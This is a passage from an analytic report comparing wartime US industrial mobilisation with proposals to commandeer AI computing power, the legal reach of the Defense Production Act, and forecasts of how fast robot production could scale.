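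This is the strongest part of the analogy, and compute does better here than wartime industry did, though there are practical limits. By Liang's figures, almost three quarters of the world's compute is outside the largest sites, and one training run spread over hundreds of buildings would need fast links between them. Google and Amazon make many of the chips that Nvidia does not, and engineers would have to adapt software to each type. These problems matter for one enormous training run, but much less if the government wants to run many copies of an existing model, for example to look for weaknesses in software or to screen possible drugs.

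The bigger difference from 1939 is that AI chips are already in use. Much of American industry stood idle then, but companies buy AI chips because customers are waiting to use them. Most of the compute is not at the leading AI developers, as Epoch AI found, but others are using it. In the terms used for the 1930s, compute has a great deal of latent capacity and hardly any slack.

A government that took chips would therefore be taking them from civilians, but the loss might be smaller than it sounds. Global AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the government took half of it, commercial users would have about as much as they had seven months earlier. That would hurt companies that had built products on the newest capacity, and the loss would grow if the government took new chips as well.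 Still, American drivers gave up far more when the government stopped tyre sales to them.

### Expanding it

Sales of AI computing power are already growing at something like the rate of wartime arms production. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. American munitions output grew about 2.9-fold a year between 1941 and 1943, according to Goldsmith.

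The wartime example doesn't show that a government could speed up the growth of AI computing power. American arms makers grew quickly from a very low base, with idle workers, new buildings and new machines. The chip industry has already been growing fast for years, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there late in 2024. Chip-making equipment is now the bottleneck, as machine tools were in 1941, because factories need it before they can make anything.

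A war over Taiwan would put the United States in roughly the position it was in with rubber in early 1942, when it had a stockpile but had lost its supplier. Chips last longer than tyres, so the existing stock would keep working for years, but it would grow very little because only factories outside Taiwan could add to it. China would also lose access to TSMC, and Huawei, whose output is a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, would need years to close the gap.

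Newly made chips also need new electricity, while redirected chips already have a supply. Aschenbrenner thought 10 gigawatts was quite feasible, as it would take a few per cent of American natural gas production. Berg and Ho noted that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. They added that companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and that the government could put the project's orders first. Power could also come from converting existing industry. An aluminium smelter may use a gigawatt, and Aschenbrenner said the easy course would be to buy the smelter and use its power for a data centre. Companies mostly don't do this, because smelters have long-term contracts and people dislike the idea, but a government could insist on it in an emergency.

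Opposition from the public may be harder to overcome. In several states residents have fought data centres over electricity bills, water and noise. Patel told Aschenbrenner that in the war people wanted the bomb to beat the Nazis, while an AI project would raise their energy prices and automate their jobs. He also found a wartime parallel in the strikes through which American factories lost millions of hours of work into 1941. The government got its war plants built anyway, and Berg and Ho point out that the Manhattan Project forced homeowners to move. Satellite images show that villages in Horinger were cleared for the data centres. Americans put up with evictions during a world war, but they would probably not do so for an AI race that most of them did not feel was an emergency.

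### AI investment and the wartime burden

The companies building AI data centres already spend a larger share of GDP than the Apollo programme did. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had capital spending of roughly $400 billion in 2025 and planned more than $600 billion for 2026. These totals include warehouses, ordinary computing and sites abroad, so they overstate American investment in AI. Epoch AI measures American AI investment more carefully by adding up data centre construction, networking equipment, and computer spending above its 2015 to 2022 trend. That investment is probably between 1 and 2 per cent of GDP.

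The figure in the war plants row is the nearly $20 billion of capacity complete or under way by mid-1943, divided by three years of GDP.

| | Share of US GDP (%) |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4 |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8 |
| Five companies' capital spending, 2025 | about 1.3 |
| Five companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | about 2 |
| New war plants, yearly average, mid-1940 to mid-1943 | about 4.5 |
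| All defence spending, fiscal 1941 | 5.6 |
| All defence spending, fiscal 1944 | 37.9 |

The fairest comparison is with the war plants, since data centres are also industrial facilities. On that basis, the AI build-out is between a quarter and a half as large as the wartime one. The country could afford much more, but money does not limit the supply of chips. If the government doubled the budget next year, it would mostly be bidding against the companies for the chips TSMC could make.

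### Time

The United States had eighteen months between the fall of France and Pearl Harbor, and needed about two more years to arm fully. The time it would have in an AI emergency depends on the kind of emergency.

In an emergency that lasted weeks, as a large cyberattack or disease outbreak might, only the chips already running would matter. Over a year, the government could also direct new chips to its own use and help finish half-built data centres faster. New chip factories and large power plants would matter only in a contest of three years or more.

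Aschenbrenner's two main ideas are in tension here. He argues that latent capacity decides long contests, but he also thinks that AI will soon do AI research. He thinks a one-year lead could then separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones, and even six months would make a huge difference. If he is right, the contest could be over before anyone finished building a factory, and the existing stock of computing power would matter most. He would reply that industrial capacity matters again afterwards, when the winner wants to build robots and drones, but that would do little for a country that had already lost the AI contest.

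### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 descends from the wartime powers, including the priority ratings. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Congress had last extended the act to September 2026. The Energy Department was still announcing awards under it in October. Three of the act's titles, or parts, bear on AI.

| Part | What the president may do | Use connected with AI |
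|---|---|---|
| Title I | Put defence orders first, require companies to accept contracts, allocate materials, services and facilities | Threat against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Title III | Use grants, loans and purchase commitments to expand production | Grid and energy projects, from April 2026 |
| Title VII | Collect information from companies | President Biden's order that AI developers report on training and safety tests, since rescinded |

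The power to put defence orders first is well established, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. It would let the government get computing services ahead of other customers. But priority ratings don't add capacity, and in 1942 they stopped working once everyone had a high one.

The power to allocate is much closer to what a national project would need. The Act lets the president allocate services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks national defence requires. The government used this power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and has barely used it since, so nobody knows how courts would treat an order handing over a company's data centres.

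The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was over the narrower question of how the military could use them. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. On 24 February 2026 he threatened to use the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

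Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government's legal case depends on what it was asking for. If it wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, it could say it was only changing the terms of sale, and the broad wording on allocation arguably supports that argument. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the product, and that the regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply. If the government wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety limits, that would look much more like a new product, and the company could also object that the order compelled its speech. He adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, since a credible threat might be enough.

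The government has used Title III for something closer to wartime plant finance. On 20 April 2026 President Trump signed five determinations under section 303 of the Act, covering the electric grid, large-scale energy infrastructure, natural gas, coal and petroleum, and waived the section's usual requirements (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *President Trump Invokes War Powers*, 2026). In the grid determination, he found transformers, transmission lines, substations and high-voltage circuit breakers "essential to the national defense" (Federal Register, 2026). He based the determination on large-scale infrastructure on the national energy emergency he had declared in January 2025 (Federal Register, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes the Energy Department's resulting authority to offer grants,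 loans and purchase commitments as broad.

These items are relevant to powering data centres, but the sums are small. Congress provided $1 billion, available until September 2027. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the department set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal. Up to $50 million more would add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. The $1 billion is about 0.003 per cent of current GDP. The Defense Plant Corporation committed more than $9 billion during the war years, when GDP rose from about $100 billion a year to about $220 billion.

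### The case against a state-led project

Wartime governments had to pay for the factories because companies would not. Today companies are funding AI computing themselves, partly by borrowing, and spending a larger share of GDP than the Apollo program did. A government that seized their chips would also take away the revenue that pays for the next ones, and investors who feared another seizure might stop building, much as American arms makers did after 1918.

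Reorganising an industry takes time as well. When France nationalised its aircraft firms in 1936 and 1937, it lost about two years of production just before it needed the planes. Epoch estimates the total gain from a national AI project at two years. Moving thousands of engineers and several incompatible kinds of chip into one organisation might go better than the French effort, but it would have to go very smoothly to preserve that gain.

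A single project is also more vulnerable to one bad decision. Jesse Jones could delay synthetic rubber by more than a year because he alone controlled the money. Tank builders, by contrast, tried three substitute engines at once, which frustrated the Army's mechanics but kept tank production going. Several competing AI developers waste some compute by repeating each other's work, but they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

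A government might also use its power over computing for other purposes. Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Roll Call found that Republican candidates in contested races attended several of the October announcements of energy money. In November the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board into reinstating its chief executive. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened", according to Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*. A government that controlled most of the country's compute would have much more leverage than that. Aschenbrenner himself warned that a dictatorship with superintelligent AI could make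 itself almost impossible to remove.

An openly national project could also start a race with China. China has so far built much less than it could, and an American crash programme would give it a good reason to build more. Aschenbrenner thought the most dangerous situation was one in which the two countries were only months apart, because neither would have time to make its systems safe.

These objections apply most strongly to pooling the chips and running the laboratories, and much less to public funding for things that companies have little reason to build in advance, such as spare chip-making capacity outside Taiwan or a reserve of transformers. A small synthetic rubber industry would have been similar insurance in 1940.

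## Wartime growth rates in forecasts of robot production

A company can copy an AI model onto new chips within hours, but it has to build every robot out of metal, motors and wiring. If AI did most of the thinking work in an economy, the output of houses, food and weapons would depend on how fast factories could make machines to do the physical work. Forecasters use the Second World War to estimate that speed because it is the best-known case of a large economy quickly turning its factories to complicated new products.

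The forecasts start from a tiny robot industry. Fortune (2026) reports that 13,000 humanoid robots (machines with roughly a human shape) were shipped in 2025, while Wang's *Humanoid robot production surges* (2026) says more than 20,000 were produced. Chinese firms make nearly all of them. Shipments should pass 50,000 in 2026, about three times the 2025 number, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). More than 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or collecting training data.

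### Epoch AI's multipliers

Denain and Rivière (2026) make the most careful use of the wartime record in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI. They imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that money and demand no longer limit production, but that ordinary managers and workers still run the factories without help from superhuman AI or the robots themselves.

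They collected cases in which a sudden shock raised demand for a complicated product, and compared the product's yearly multiplier (one year's output divided by the previous year's) before and after the shock. The last column below divides the multiplier after the shock by the multiplier before it.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
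| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. They then apply this speed-up to the present growth of each kind of robot. Four-legged robots, for example, have been doubling every 10 months. The conversion is

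yearly multiplier = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

so a 10-month doubling time is a multiplier of about 2.3. Multiplying by 1.4 and 2.2 gives 3.2 and 5.1, or doubling times of about 7 and 5 months. Denain and Rivière round this to 5 to 8 months. The same sum for the other kinds gives:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time now (months) | Yearly multiplier now | Doubling time after a shock (months) |
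|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 | 4.0 | 4 to 5 |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 | 2.3 | 5 to 7 |
| Drone | 16 million | 33 | 1.3 | 8 to 14 |
| Wheeled (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 42 | 1.2 | 8 to 16 |
| Factory arm | 570,000 | 98 | 1.1 | 10 to 20 |

They distrust the growth rate in the humanoid row, because going from hundreds to thousands is easy and few buyers yet put the machines to productive use. Their scenario therefore assumes that growth in humanoid output slows to one doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when output would be about 200,000 a year. If the shock came then, three years at the faster rate would raise output to 10 to 30 million a year.

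### The multipliers against wartime output

As a check, the next table shows how many times larger American output was each year than the year before. The figures for munitions as a whole are based on Goldsmith's estimates. The first column uses double the July to December counts of fighters and tanks for 1940.

| | 1940–41 | 1941–42 | 1942–43 | 1943–44 | Epoch's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
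| Fighters | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Tanks | 6.1 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4.47 |
| Synthetic rubber (GR-S) | no figure | no figure | 49 | 3.7 | 4.65 |
| All munitions | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 | none |

The tank multiplier depends almost entirely on the starting point. Production grew from 331 tanks in the second half of 1940 to 29,497 in 1943, an average factor of 4.47 a year over three years, which matches Epoch's figure. Starting from the 4,052 tanks of 1941 gives an average factor of 2.7, hardly more than the 2.57 that Epoch gives for the years before the shock. The pre-shock figure is also uncertain, since MacArthur had counted only twelve tanks built between the First World War and 1933. Tank production growth could have sped up by a factor of 1.7 or hardly at all.

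The fighter figure is more reliable, though 2.8 is about the best single year, and the industry did not sustain that rate. Rubber output grew 49-fold in 1943 because the country had made less than 4,000 tons in 1942. An average that includes growth from such a small base is a poor guide to an industry that already makes thousands of robots a month.

Multiplying the old growth rate by a speed-up also assumes that a fast-growing industry gains as much from a shock as a slow-growing one. Humanoid robot output has been growing about as fast as tank output did on average during the war, but without an emergency. In Epoch's scenario, it grows another 50- to 150-fold over three years. Fighter output grew about tenfold between 1941 and 1944, and munitions output as a whole grew about 25-fold between 1940 and 1943. Tank output grew 45-fold or 90-fold from 1940 to 1943, depending on how one treats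 the half-year.

Robot production could grow faster than wartime arms production, which was limited because the Army stopped wanting more tanks and the whole economy was running out of workers. A cheap robot that could replace a labourer might find buyers for much longer. Denain and Rivière make this point themselves, but add that a wartime government can order whole industries to switch production, which is a reason to expect slower growth for robots.

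### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière also made a bottom-up estimate, starting from what a robot factory needs. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think a new plant in China would take about six to nine months if money were not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but refitting an existing car plant can take six to ten months.

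These times run only to the start of production, and the war suggests that the slower part comes afterwards. Chrysler also delivered its first tank eight months after signing its contract, but needed another 20 months to reach full rate. The best-known robot factory, RoboFab, is also far below its full rate. It belongs to the American firm Agility and makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, against a target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière base their estimate of floor space on the assumption that RoboFab will reach 6,000, at least 12 times what it makes now. On that basis, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building and staffing them would take perhaps 80,000 to 160,000 people. Willow Run alone employed 42,000, so labour looks like a minor obstacle.

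Parts are a bigger constraint. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful enough that robots would use only a small share of the supply. The exception is the reducer, a precision gear unit between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. World factories make about 3 million a year of one type, planetary reducers, and a fairly simple humanoid uses six, so current output would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. A second type, which robot makers often use in elbows, sets the same limit. Dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot.

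Reducers are easier to make than chips, and Chinese firms are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 without a shock, and think a 10- to 30-fold rise is plausible if there is one. The American machine-tool industry is a fair comparison because it also made precision metal goods that other factories were waiting for. Its shipments rose between six- and sevenfold from 1939 to 1942. The same growth in reducers would support a little over 3 million humanoids a year.

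They lower their final estimate for the end of 2030 accordingly. They regard 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year as clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million as plausible if gear makers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million as requiring unusual luck. Growth from 200,000 to 5 million would be 25-fold, the same as the growth in American munitions output over three years. The lower figures therefore fit the wartime record, but most of the 10 to 30 million range from the multipliers does not.

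Forecasters expect much less without a shock. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a projection of 500,000 shipments in 2030, and Omdia expects annual shipments to pass a million by the early 2030s.

### A billion robots from car plants

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an essay that reached the discussion site LessWrong in January 2025, starts from the fact that car companies switched to planes and tanks within a few years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and conversion wastes half the capacity, then

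135 billion × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

which he rounds to a billion, perhaps in under five years. He offers this as an order of magnitude and asks people who know manufacturing to correct it. Without the car plants, he thinks it would take far longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, and therefore 17 years if output doubles every year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied in the discussion thread *Once robots can do physical jobs*. He guessed that a wartime-style effort run by people without advanced AI could raise robot output tenfold a year, reaching a billion in five years. With superintelligent AI in charge, he thought it would take about one year. He had concluded from a quick search that production of combat aircraft rose tenfold in one or two years and then doubled yearly. Two tenfold years followed by three doublings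 would take output from 10,000 robots to 8 million, far short of a billion. Todd pointed out that wartime production never rose tenfold for five years in a row, and that fighter output took about three years to rise tenfold once.

Counting capacity by weight has a worse problem, similar to the one with Reuther's count of idle car machines in 1940. As several readers objected, a kilogram of robot needs far more machining than a kilogram of car. They also named materials that might run short, such as lithium for batteries and rare earth metals for motors. Reducers are the clearest example of the gap, since a billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 2,000 times the world's present output of these parts. Todd replied that a factor of two for extra processing was fair but hardly changed an order-of-magnitude estimate. A factor of 2,000 would change it greatly.

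People disagree about how much a robot resembles a car. One reader thought the closest comparison was to surgical robots and the chambers of chip-making machines, which technicians build largely by hand, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Kokotajlo answered that Tesla makes both cars and robots, that the two share batteries, motors and sensors, and that a factory robot can be clumsy, slow and short-lived. An interviewee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expected 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion good robots.

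Tesla has since begun to test this question at its plant in Fremont, California. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line there in May 2026, and the company replaced that line with one for its humanoid robot, Optimus, as the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *马斯克发布大合照* (2026). Workers tore out the car line and installed new equipment, including lines bought in Germany and dozens of smaller ones for motors and batteries. Tesla kept the building and the staff, much as carmakers did in Detroit in 1942. Its goal is a million robots a year, but Elon Musk, its chief executive, warned that output would rise slowly at first because the robot has about 10,000 unique parts and is nothing like a car.

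Todd's cost estimates are also optimistic. He starts from $100,000 a robot and assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, Wright's old figure, so ten doublings bring it to about $10,000. With a 10 per cent saving per doubling, closer to what the Liberty yards achieved in labour, ten doublings would leave the cost near $35,000, although general technical progress might cut it further.

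He allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance. A reader replied that a car running 20 hours a day would cover a million miles in three years and need about 22 times the usual repairs, at a cost of more than twice its price every year. Even with that much maintenance, a $10,000 robot would cost about $3 an hour, well below any American wage. Heavy maintenance would hurt supply more than demand, because the spare gears would come from the same factories as the gears for new robots.

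### The industrial explosion

Todd and Kokotajlo both expect advanced AI to speed things up, and Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the institute Forethought, try to say by how much. They describe a feedback loop in which robots build factories that build more and better robots. It would begin after AI had already taken over most thinking work, and go through three stages:

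1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI watches workers through cameras and phones and tells them what to do.
2. **Autonomous factories.** Robots replace the workers, and can then make more robots without them.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines, which work faster, build almost anything.

They estimate that the first stage could multiply physical output about tenfold. AI might raise average workers to the level of the best (2 times), raise average firms to the level of the best (3 times), and move former office workers into manual jobs (2 times). These factors probably overlap, since the best firms owe part of their lead to better workers and machines. Firms would also have to make these gains while changing products, and Field found that American factories became less productive during such changes. Real output in the whole American economy rose by less than 80 per cent from 1940 to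 1944, with 17 million more people at work or in uniform.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, though their appendix settles on "a few years". The difference matters a great deal because of what they assume next. As robots get cheaper to make, growth speeds up, and if robots follow the learning curve of the economy as a whole, the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in number. With a first doubling time of T, the time taken is

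3T + 3T/2 + 3T/4 + … = 6T

Reaching any given number of robots takes less than 6 years if the initial doubling time, T, is one year, and less than 18 if T is three. The first three doublings take half of that time. The wartime record is most relevant to those years, when people and existing factories still do much of the work.

The learning curve is uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar based theirs on other industries because they could not find trustworthy data for robots. Wartime shipyards and factories also lost some of their gains from learning when they changed models, and an industrial explosion would involve changing models constantly.

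*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues, models its robot boom directly on the wartime conversion of car plants. Superintelligent AI runs the conversion about five times faster than in the war, and by the end of 2028 factories make a million robots a month. Output rises about 200-fold in two years, from 50,000 or 60,000 robots in 2026, which is three to four times the growth rate of American fighter production. The scenario therefore needs most of the fivefold speed-up, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call a reasonable guess, though they say they are very uncertain.

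They support it by calculating that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a robot economy might reproduce itself about as fast. But a car plant mostly assembles parts that other firms have made. The calculation leaves out the steel mills, battery plants, mines and gear makers, which would also have to double.
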